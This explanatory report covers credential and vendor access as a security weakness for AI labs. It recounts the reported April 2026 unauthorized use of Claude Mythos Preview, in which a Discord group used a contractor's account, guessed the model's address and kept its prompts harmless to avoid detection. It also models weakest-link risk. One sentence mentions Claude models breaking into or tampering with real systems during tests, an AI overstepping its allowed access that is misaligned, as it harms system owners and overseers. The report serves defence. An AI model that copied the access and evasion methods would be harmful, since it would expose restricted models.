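# Vendor access and issued credentials as a weak point in AI lab security

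## Outside access to AI labs: who has it and what a credential does

AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, let many outsiders into parts of their systems. They buy training data from suppliers, rent computers from cloud companies, hire testers, and build on software that other people maintain. In 2026 the leading labs also gave only selected organisations access to some of their most capable models, mostly for computer security work. All of this access depends on credentials, a term for anything that a system accepts as proof of the right to enter, such as a password, key, token or login session. A person who obtains someone else's credential can usually do whatever the rightful holder could.

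### What a lab has to protect

A trained model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. With enough hardware, they can run it without the lab's filters, retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and give it to others, none of which the lab can undo.

Querying a model gives a user much less than having its weights. The user sends text to the lab's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay with the lab. The lab can filter and record the text in both directions, and it can disable the user's credentials. An intruder who gains query access to a restricted model (one its developer offers to selected users but not to the public) loses that access once the lab notices and cuts it off. The intruder keeps whatever the model has already written, and if the model is good at finding software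 flaws, a few days of answers could be valuable. "Access to" an unreleased model can mean either query access or stolen weights, but only stolen weights put the model itself permanently outside the lab's control.

Public and restricted models can be more alike than their names suggest. The AI lab Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone and offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted users, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A vetted account therefore gives access to largely the same model with fewer restrictions, and anyone who steals its login gets the same access.

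Labs also guard their training data and methods, since a rival could learn a lot from which data a lab buys and how its graders score answers. Source code and internal messages are valuable in themselves, and employees sometimes paste passwords and keys into them.

### The outsiders

| Outsider | What it typically receives |
|---|---|
| Data suppliers and their contractors | Task instructions, grading rules, model answers to score; sometimes accounts on the lab's own tools |
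| Outside testers | Early versions of models or safeguards, often with fewer restrictions than the public gets |
| Cloud hosts | Weights running on machines that the host owns; the accounts of customers who reach the model through the host |
| Inference providers, which run models for others and charge by use | Customers' prompts, often customers' keys, and the weights of the models they run |
| Monitoring tools | Records of prompts and answers, or a key that reads an account's settings |
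| Business software for chat, documents and support | Internal messages and files, plus tokens that link one product to another |
| Open-source packages | No account, but their code runs inside the lab's or a vendor's systems and can read credentials stored there |
| Partners | Accounts and keys for a restricted model |

Much of this access passes through vendor environments, which are computer systems run by or for an outside supplier and from which people can reach a lab's models or data. The lab does not administer those systems and may not know everyone who uses them. For example, a data supplier contracts with the lab, then recruits its own contractors, who may work from home on their own computers.

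Testers need access that would be dangerous in other hands, because testing the finished public product comes too late to fix much. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave several early versions of its constitutional classifiers to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. These classifiers are filters that catch attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, and the testers found a range of weaknesses in them before and after release. An intruder who gets into a tester's account could therefore reach an unfinished defence and, through the tester's notes, a list of its weaknesses.

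Security products add to the number of key holders. Cloudflare, a network and security company, offers a scanner that connects to a customer's Anthropic account and looks for problems such as unused API keys. Cloudflare rightly limits the scanner's credentials to read-only access, but the customer has still issued another credential to another company. Open-source packages can have access to keys without being issued any. LiteLLM had such access because it passes requests to many companies' models, and attackers who compromised the package tried to steal the keys.

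### Passwords, sessions, keys and tokens

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. When an engineer signs in to a store of source code, her password and a code from her phone authenticate her. A table of permissions then authorizes her to read one project and change another. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it gives access to. A thief who uses her credential gets past authentication but still has only the engineer's permissions, so a narrow scope limits the damage even when nobody has noticed the theft.

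Passwords are the easiest credentials to steal because people reuse them and type them into fake login pages. Multi-factor authentication requires additional proof of identity. A code from a phone helps, but an attacker can collect it through a fake page too and use it immediately. A hardware security key is stronger. This small device uses a private key that never leaves it to sign a new challenge at each login, and the signature doesn't work on any other site. Security teams call such methods phishing-resistant.

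After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that shows the user has already signed in, so the check doesn't have to be repeated at every click. Someone who copies the token from the browser can often get in without the password or the hardware key, even if the login itself was secure.

Software needs credentials too. One program sends requests to another through an application programming interface (API), and an API key is a long random string that the calling program sends with each request. The key often belongs to a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Because nobody is present to touch a hardware key when the program runs, its credential has to be stored somewhere the program can read. A credential stored this way is called a secret, and configuration files and automated build systems contain many of them.

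OAuth is the standard for letting one product act on a user's account at another without sharing the password. For example, when an employee allows a scheduling tool to read the company calendar, the calendar service issues the tool a token that specifies what the tool may do. This is safer than sharing the password, but the employee may forget having granted access, and depending on the service, the token may keep working after a password change.

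### What the server receives

A program that calls Claude sends something close to this, in the format that Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide for developers, sets out:

```
POST /v1/messages
Authorization: Bearer THE-KEY
Content-Type: application/json
```

The name of the model and the text of the prompt follow these lines. The server looks up the key, finds the account behind it, checks that the key is still valid and that the account may use the model, and returns an answer. Only the key in those lines identifies the sender. If a thief in another country copies the key and sends the same request, the server receives the same characters, finds the same account and answers, and the owner gets the bill. Encryption protects the request as it crosses the internet, but it does not protect a key that somebody has already copied from a laptop or a chat message.

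A credential of this kind is a bearer credential, which works for anyone who presents it. Session tokens and most OAuth tokens work the same way. Anthropic still supports an older type of key that belongs to a workspace (a compartment within a customer's account) rather than to a person, so the key keeps working after the employee who created it has left. The company now recommends keys tied to a named user or service account, which stop working when the customer removes that user or archives that service account.

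The server also receives the network address from which each connection comes. A customer can list the addresses from which its keys may be used, which makes a stolen key of little use elsewhere. Without such a list, an unfamiliar address is at most a hint of theft, because staff travel and software moves between data centres. Shortening a credential's lifetime also helps, by limiting how long a thief can use it. Under Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a customer's program presents a signed token from an identity provider that the customer already uses, such as Amazon's or Google's cloud, and gets back an Anthropic token that can still be stolen but expires in minutes.

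### Partner gating and Project Glasswing

Partner gating means releasing a model only to chosen organisations and enforcing that restriction through accounts and credentials. The most prominent case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally.

The reason was the model's skill at breaking software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to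 let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The same skill helps defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous outputs, so it chose to give defenders a head start. It expected that lead to be temporary, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

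Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

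An admitted organisation uses the model through its employees and programs, each of which needs a credential. Participants could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so enforcing one partner list involved the account systems of four companies. The April announcement sets no limits on users and no rules for keys. By the end of that month, members of a group on Discord, a chat service, had used the model without authorization. Participants who joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access.

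Anthropic published detailed rules in October, when it moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger scheme. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an owner or administrator applies for the whole organisation, verifies its identity, and attests that it has certain security controls. If the organisation uses a cloud host, the administrator also links the cloud account and runs a command in it to prove control. After approval, the administrator of an organisation must still, on most products, switch on access for a particular workspace or role and decide which colleagues belong to it.

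Anthropic chooses which organisations get access, and each organisation chooses its own users. Each named person's account under such an agreement is a seat. The top tier, Specialized Access, allows up to 25 approved users, and the middle tier, Red Team Access, allows up to 75. The lowest tier, Defense Access, has no default limit. Every administrator counts as a seat in the two upper tiers. An organisation that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console loses the access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Even with a limit of 25, 200 organisations with full allocations would have 5,000 people who must keep their credentials safe.

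The rules on API keys are stricter than those for ordinary customers, and not entirely consistent. Defense Access permits only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will permit none. Anthropic asks applicants for the two upper tiers to attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but its setup instructions require them to turn keys off.

Anthropic also tries to assess who else might benefit from an applicant's access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists among its grounds for refusal the risk that access could be diverted and the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to provide it. A security firm that wants to use the models on a client's systems needs separate approval, and under the managed-service arrangement the client may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model. These conditions rely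 on organisations intending to comply, so they don't stop someone with a stolen key that still works.

### Restricted access in late 2026

Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 through the cyber programme and a parallel Life Sciences Verification Program for biology researchers. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* defines the tiers of the company's access programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for cybersecurity. Individual members must register a hardware security key whose private key cannot be copied. For software that uses the API, OpenAI instead ties access to a project that the organisation's owner has enabled, and the software presents that project's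 API key. For GPT-6 Cyber, the organisation needs a further approval and OpenAI checks that requests come from a listed network address, so a copied key alone should not be enough.

Google runs the Fairwind Program for governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and similar defenders. Google released its newest gated model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November 2026, less than two weeks after selected defenders had received it (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A cybersecurity version with fewer guardrails remains inside Fairwind, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires phishing-resistant login for each user and forbids partners to share or sell their access. Partners may admit only their own security teams and must track which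 employees use the model and how.

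## The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders were using the model without permission. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the address where the model was running.

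Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from this article, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), and from one unnamed source who spoke to its reporters and feared reprisal. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a discussion page on a technology news site, quotes several of the article's paragraphs, which indicate that this source was the contractor's worker. The main source therefore took part in the access and had good reason to make it sound harmless.

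### What the group told Bloomberg

According to the passages on Slashdot, the person had done contract evaluation work for a company that gave them permission to use Anthropic's models and the software for evaluating them. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. The group also runs bots that search GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and other unsecured pages for details that AI labs have left exposed. Its members worked out where Mythos was likely to be from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. The person said these details had come out in the recent breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to several labs.

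By the same account, the group wanted to play with new models and sent Mythos no prompts about cybersecurity. It gave the model simple tasks such as building websites, partly to avoid detection by Anthropic. The harmless tasks are therefore weak evidence of harmless intentions, since someone with worse plans would also have wanted to avoid detection. The person also claimed that the group could access many other unreleased Anthropic models.

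The source supported some of this account by showing Bloomberg reporters screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to an extract in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could reach Mythos while the reporters were watching. But the public has only the group's own account of what members had typed over the previous two weeks, how many of them had used the model, and whether anyone had passed the access on.

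### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through one of its vendor environments, without confirming that the access had taken place. In a 22 April statement to PYMNTS, reported in *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company added that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its outside vendors or of any effect on its own systems.

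Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports that Anthropic had not said when the access happened or whether anyone had taken data. Unnamed people told Techopedia that the activity seemed to involve an external development platform rather than Anthropic's production API. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, which draws on the news agency AFP, likewise describes the vendor environment as isolated from the systems for paying customers. If that is right, the group reached the model by a different route from ordinary Glasswing partners.

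The finding of no wider impact came within about a day of Bloomberg's article, before any investigation could have been finished. It also didn't settle the claim about other unreleased models, though Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) found no confirmed evidence for that claim. Botcrawl's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Fell Into the Wrong Hands* points out that unverified screenshots of purported internal Anthropic systems are a separate matter. They don't strengthen the case that the group got beyond the vendor.

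Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes to the company's security but links them to other incidents, in which Claude models broke into or otherwise tampered with real systems during tests. In three of those incidents, a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment gave the models internet access. The name of the vendor in the April case, the number of people who used Mythos and the date Anthropic cut them off also seem to be unpublished.

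### The start date and the owner of the credentials

Bloomberg reported that the first unauthorized access came on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) dates to Tuesday 7 April. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) also dates the first access to 7 April and attributes that date to the group itself.

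Later coverage is less precise about the date. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) says the group gained access "just days after" the release, which would fit a date such as 10 April, but it also says the group had used Mythos since its launch. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, describes many attempts before the group succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with access on the first day unless the attempts took only hours. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, dates the access to February and calls that the day of the model's debut, which is wrong. The best-supported date is 7 April, though it comes from the group and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

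People who already had the naming format and a vendor account could have prepared their guesses before the announcement, which makes the same-day entry less surprising. The model was already running by then, since Anthropic had let partners use it for some weeks, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. Its name was also public. Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March, after Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

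Reports also differ on whose credentials the group used. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they belonged to the member who worked as a contractor. Hackread reports that unauthorized users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors that do penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system). It attributes this to Bloomberg, but the Bloomberg passages that Slashdot reproduces do not include this claim. They describe a person with permission to evaluate models, which better supports the account that the group used the contractor's own valid access.

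The two versions are closer than they look, because everyone in the group except the worker was relying on someone else's credential. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker opened the model to the others, but nobody has publicly explained how. The worker may have shared a key, let the others use a logged-in session, or typed in requests for them. The method matters for prevention because tying a credential to one device makes it hard to copy but doesn't stop someone at that device from entering a friend's prompts.

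It is also unclear whether the contract work was still going on. Quiroz-Gutierrez and Hackread treat the person as a current contractor, while National Technology News' *Anthropic investigates unauthorised access to powerful Mythos AI model* refers to "prior authorised access". Bloomberg's wording, that the person "has permission" through a company for which they "have performed contract work", is consistent with either. Somebody should have revoked the access if the work had ended. If the work was continuing, the access itself was legitimate, but it is still unexplained why it extended to Mythos and how other people came to use it.

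### Why a hidden address does not control access

An access control checks who is sending a request. If a server instead relies on people not knowing its address, anyone who learns the address can do what an invited user can, and the server can't distinguish between them.

Accounts of the Mythos case disagree about what the group guessed. Bloomberg's source described it as an online location, and Hackread called it a web address. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, says the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". This is plausible, since API requests specify a model by name, but Fry was commenting as an outsider. The weakness is the same in both versions, because a model name, like a web address, only tells the server what the sender wants.

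Labels of this kind are easy to guess because people design them to be readable and consistent. Suppose a lab builds each label from a known product name, one of ten versions and one of thirty dates. That gives 10 × 30 = 300 possibilities, few enough for a person to try by hand in an afternoon. An API key with 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and no computer could try a meaningful share of them.

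A long random address can therefore work as a bearer credential, as it does in services that share documents by secret link, but it's a poor one for a restricted model. All users have the same address, so the lab can't withdraw it from one of them without changing it for everyone. It also tends to end up in browser histories, log files and published code, which is where the Discord group's bots were looking. A predictable format is worse still, since one leak reveals the likely addresses of models the lab has yet to build.

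Hiding a model's address deters some casual snooping, but it is dangerous when it replaces an entitlement check, in which a server confirms that a particular account may use a particular model. With that check in place, the server would have refused the group access even if they had guessed the address correctly.

### How each control performed

Glasswing's partner list determined which organisations Anthropic invited, and nobody has reported that an impostor got onto it. The group didn't need to be on the list because it got in through a company that evaluated models for Anthropic, and a lab may give evaluators access to unreleased models whether or not they are on a partner list. Bloomberg withheld the company's name, so the public can't tell whether it was also a Glasswing partner.

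Authentication on the vendor account worked in the narrow sense that the credential was genuine and the vendor had given it to a real worker, but the account did not prevent other people from using the model. It is impossible to judge whether the vendor broke any of Anthropic's rules, because neither company has published them.

If the Discord group described its own method correctly, it guessed the hidden address with the help of a naming format from Mercor's breached data. That format would have been of little use to someone without a working account. The compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source package, did lead to the Mercor breach, but Tom's Hardware overstates the connection when it concludes that the Mercor breach then caused the one at Anthropic.

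The entitlement check probably failed too, although the details are missing. The vendor environment may have had no such check, so any valid account there could call any model whose name the user knew. Or the check may have existed, but with a permission so broad that it covered every model Anthropic had put up for evaluation. One Slashdot commenter guessed at something like this second explanation, a general preview group that Anthropic used for several products. The unauthorized users' claim to have reached other unreleased models would fit both explanations.

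A third possibility is that the vendor had assigned the worker to evaluate Mythos. In that case the check worked as intended, and the worker's only fault was letting others in. But a vendor would normally tell an assigned worker where to find the model, and this group had to guess.

Usage monitoring did not stop the group in two weeks, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group still had access when the story broke. Anthropic has not said when it first knew. Its reference to "a report" suggests that it learned of the access from journalists, but security teams sometimes watch an intruder for a while before acting, so it may have known earlier.

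By asking only for simple websites, the group could evade monitoring that looks for dangerous prompts, but a vendor's account calling Mythos on the day of its announcement would still stand out in a record of which accounts use which models. Doyle's article includes a comment that monitoring should have caught the use. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Summer Fowler, a faculty member at the security research firm, recommends logs that record "not just who got in, but what model they touched and why". If the activity took place on an external platform, as Techopedia's sources believed, the useful logs may have been the vendor's, and Anthropic may not have been reading them.

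According to Anthropic's early and incomplete account, the separation between the vendor environment and its own systems seems to have held. The group had query access, which Anthropic could cut off, and nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights.

### A vendor's lapse or a failed gate

In *Mythos*, the blogger Kian Kyars (2026) called the incident "mostly a permissions bug with better branding". There is a fair case for that view. A few enthusiasts used the model to build websites, Anthropic could revoke their access, there were no known victims of an attack, and the people Anthropic had meant to help went on using their head start. On the day Bloomberg published its report, Mozilla announced that it had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox using Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI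 model*, the access undermined the reasoning behind the head start but did not entirely defeat it.

Others thought the group's small size made matters worse. Hart, in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, saw no good excuse for letting outsiders access a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that the breach had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern, and a Day-One guess", and that the controlled release had failed before the model's capabilities became relevant. Tech Brew's headline makes a similar point, that the hobbyists had the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

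David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, considered a leak nearly inevitable. He told Fortune that Anthropic had given some 40 companies access, and that thousands of people inside them probably had it. This is a reasonable worry about limiting access to partners, but it doesn't explain the April case, in which the leak came through an evaluator's contractor and not, as far as anyone has reported, through a partner's employee.

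No public evidence shows that anyone else obtained similar access to the model. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached it if a random Discord group could, and National Technology News asks whether others had. An intelligence service could certainly have found the same route, and would have had more patience and money. But the group's success depended on having a member with a valid account. A foreign service would have needed to recruit such a person or steal such a credential, which is quite feasible but takes more than guessing a name.

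Daring Fireball wrote that either the security lapse was colossal or Anthropic had overstated the danger of Mythos. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, had that week called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The unauthorized access doesn't show whether Anthropic overstated the danger, because the people who got in say they asked Mythos for websites and never tried its dangerous functions.

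The milder view of the harm is probably right, although it depends heavily on the word of the people who broke the rules. The critics have the stronger case about the access restrictions. Through at least this one vendor, people Anthropic had not chosen as partners could use the model on the first day and for two weeks afterwards. The restrictions did still keep out people without a vendor account. How far the problem extended depends mostly on what the vendor account had permission to do, which Anthropic has not published. If the account covered every model under evaluation, other evaluators could have done the same thing. If Anthropic had deliberately given the worker access to Mythos, the failure was much narrower and consisted of one authorized person letting friends use the account.

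## Why one compromised credential can defeat a partner gate

The Discord group needed only one contractor's access to use Mythos Preview. A partner gate is less secure than even its weakest credential, because an attacker who fails with that credential can still try the others.

A short calculation makes the claim exact. Suppose n credentials open a restricted model. Let pᵢ be the chance that, within a year, somebody other than the rightful holder gains the use of credential i, whether by stealing it, guessing it or getting it from the holder. The chance that this credential stays safe is then 1 − pᵢ. If the fate of one credential has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them stay safe is the product of these terms, and the chance of at least one compromise is

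P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all n credentials. Every term is at most 1, so the product can't exceed its smallest term, which belongs to the weakest credential. P is therefore at least as large as the largest pᵢ. With many credentials it is usually much larger, so the gate is weaker than its weakest credential.

### An invented example

A hypothetical lab has 2,000 partner credentials and 100 vendor credentials. Each partner credential has a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, and each vendor credential has a 2% chance. These numbers are invented only to show how the formula behaves.

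| Credentials | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Average number of compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Partners only | 86.5% | 2 |
| Vendors only | 86.7% | 2 |
| Both groups | 98.2% | 4 |
| Both, with the partners' rate halved | 95.1% | 3 |
| Both, with the vendors' rate halved | 95.1% | 3 |

Even the weakest credential has only a 2% chance of compromise, but the chance that at least one credential is compromised, which is enough to defeat the gate, is 98.2%. Vendors hold fewer than 5% of the credentials but account for half of the expected compromises, because they protect them less carefully than partners do. Withdrawing one vendor credential lowers the risk about as much as withdrawing 20 partner credentials.

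Halving one group's rate barely changes the result. When each pᵢ is small, P is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the pᵢ, which is also the average number of compromises in a year. S is 4 in the example, and P stays near 100% until S falls to about 1 or 2. To bring P down to 10%, the lab would have to cut every rate by a factor of about 38.

Real programmes can be at least this large. OpenAI has scaled its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). In June, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If 100,000 credentials opened one restricted model, keeping P at 10% would require each credential to have no more than about a one-in-a-million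 chance of compromise per year.

The rates also depend on each other, since attackers choose their targets. If the partners improve their security, some attackers will try the vendors instead, and the lab will gain less than the table suggests.

### When credentials fail together

The formula depends on credentials being compromised independently, which is often a poor assumption. Suppose one supplier stores all 100 vendor credentials, and the only way to get them is to breach that supplier, which has a 2% chance of happening in a year. Each credential still has a 2% chance of compromise, and the lab still loses an average of two a year. But the chance of losing at least one falls from 86.7% to 2%, and any breach exposes all 100. The lab would typically go decades between incidents.

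When credentials tend to fail together, P lies between the largest pᵢ and the figure for independent failures. In the extreme case, the weakest credential is compromised whenever any other is, so P equals the largest pᵢ and the gate is exactly as secure as its weakest credential.

This should give a lab little comfort, because a shared supplier usually adds a new risk to the existing ones. Contractors can still lose their own passwords, and an attacker can now also breach the supplier. If that breach has probability s and is independent of the other compromises, then P = 1 − (1 − s)Π(1 − pᵢ), which is higher than before, and the worst case is larger too.

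Credentials at many organisations can also fail together without a breach at a common supplier, if they all make the same mistake. In February 2026 the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 internet-facing servers running the open-source package LiteLLM. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that 294 of them accepted the example administrator key printed in the software's setup guide. On 191 of those servers the operator had set no key, so any key would have worked, and the other 103 still had the example value.

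*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) finds similar behaviour in an economic model where products need other products as inputs. It proves that if a product is critical in the model's sense, even a small shock to its supply stops production of everything that depends on it, directly or through intermediate products. The comparison with security is loose, since a lab can keep working after a supplier's breach. But it does suggest that a list of direct suppliers is not enough to reveal a common point of failure, such as a package or host that several of them use.

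### Credentials that lead to other credentials

Many credentials give access to systems that store other credentials. These links form a graph, with a point for every credential and an arrow from A to B if someone who holds A can obtain B. A credential's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach from it by following the arrows, including models, data and more credentials.

A LiteLLM server, for example, sits between a company's own programs and the AI models it pays for, and can store an API key for every model provider the company uses. Its administrator key gives access to all of these keys and to every prompt and answer that passes through. In tests, Wiz also used the administrator key to get the cloud credentials of the machine running the server, although The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real deployment. If one of the stored keys could call a restricted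 model, anyone with the administrator key could effectively use that model too, even though the AI lab never issued the administrator key and might not know it existed.

Every credential that can lead an attacker to the model therefore matters, and there can be many more of these than the lab issued. Suppose a partner has 20 engineers who each have a key to the restricted model, and it puts one more key in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes its software. Another 200 developers can log in to the pipeline and read that key. If each credential has a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of the 21 keys the lab issued is compromised is 2.1%. Including the 200 developers' logins raises the chance to 19.8%.

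When a company stores keys for many customers, an intruder who reaches the store may get all the keys, exposing all those customers at once.

### Why a vendor may protect a lab's model too little

Vendors might have higher rates of compromise because they are smaller or less skilled, or because they have less incentive to invest in security. A vendor bears the full cost of its security measures, while much of the benefit goes to the lab.

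Economists' standard model for such cases is the weakest-link rule, under which the amount of a shared good equals the smallest contribution anyone makes to it. Hirshleifer (1983) defined the rule in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied it to computer systems. In Varian's model, each party i chooses how much effort to make, at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. With two parties, reliability depends only on the smaller effort, so neither has any reason to do more than the other. Each will match the other's effort only as long as another unit is worth its cost. At best, reliability settles at the level chosen by the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ.

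An example with invented numbers shows how large the shortfall can be. Let the chance that the system stays secure be 1 − e^(−x), where x is the smaller of the two parties' efforts, and let each unit of effort cost either party 1. The lab values a secure model at 100, while the vendor values it at 5, mainly because of its contract and reputation. A party with value v stops adding effort when v × e^(−x) = 1, or x = ln v.

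The lab would therefore like an effort of 4.6, for 99% security. The vendor stops at 1.6, so security is 80% whatever else the lab does. The best joint choice is an effort of about 4.0 from each, which gives 98% security. Raising both efforts to that level would cost 4.7 in total and be worth 18 to the lab, so the lab could pay the vendor's share and still have a large net gain.

People do not always neglect a weakest link. When the smallest effort decides the outcome, nobody can leave the work to someone else. Hirshleifer found that parties fall less far short of the ideal under this rule than when their contributions add up. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* also showed the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. Varian shows that identical parties can reach the ideal level without outside pressure.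 Problems arise when the parties have unequal stakes or costs. If their costs differ, adding more parties makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive.

In a partner gate, unlike in Varian's model, every credential adds risk, not only the weakest one. This gives vendors another reason to spend too little on security. Even if a single vendor held all 100 vendor credentials in the first example and protected them perfectly, the partners would still lose at least one credential in 86.5% of years. The vendor's effort would keep the gate intact only in the remaining 13.5%. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found in *Interdependent Security* that the incentive to invest in protection can approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. For identical parties, they often found two stable outcomes, one in which everybody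 invests and one in which nobody does.

These models leave out some of the vendor's losses. A vendor that causes a breach may lose customers even if someone else has already let an intruder in, which gives it a reason to be careful. The models also don't measure what AI vendors spend. They show why a lab shouldn't expect even an honest, competent vendor to protect a model as carefully as the lab would.

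Varian shows that a standard of due care works better than making the vendor pay for every breach. If the lab could recover all its losses from the vendor, it would have little reason to take care itself, and under the weakest-link rule both parties have to take care. Under a due care standard, a party that meets the standard owes nothing after a breach, and one that falls short pays the other's costs, so both have a reason to meet it.

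### When one compromise does little harm

P is a good measure of the risk if every credential opens the same model and one intruder is enough to cause the harm. A lab is close to that situation if it wants to keep a model's abilities entirely secret, or to keep the model from one capable government. In many other cases, P overstates the risk.

Credentials often differ in scope. Some give access to the restricted model with few safeguards, some to a more limited version, and some only to reports. If the harm from different compromises adds up, a better measure than P is the expected loss, Σ pᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss from a compromise of credential i. Piecemeal improvements are worth much more by this measure. Halving the vendors' rate in the first example lowers P by only three percentage points, but it cuts the expected loss by a quarter if all the losses are equal.

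In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman rejects the saying about the weakest link altogether because well-designed systems have several layers of defence. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house may still set off the alarm. If an electronic payment card's own security fails, the operator can still limit the loss by looking for impossible patterns in the transactions and blocking the card. In the partner example, suppose a second layer stopped nine out of ten intruders who had a working credential. The annual chance that at least one got through would fall from 98.2% to 33%, a much larger reduction than the lab would get by halving one group's rate.

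Hoepman is right about well-layered systems, but the second layer has to work on every route to the model. In the April case, whatever monitoring existed did not stop the group in two weeks. The value of detection also depends on how quickly someone can do harm. Blocking a payment card soon after a fraud usually keeps the loss small, but blocking an AI account helps less if the intruder already has the answer they wanted.

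Some harmful projects do need long or heavy use. Anthropic reported in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but this took about 50 organisations using the model at large scale. An intruder with one account would probably find far fewer before the lab noticed the usage.

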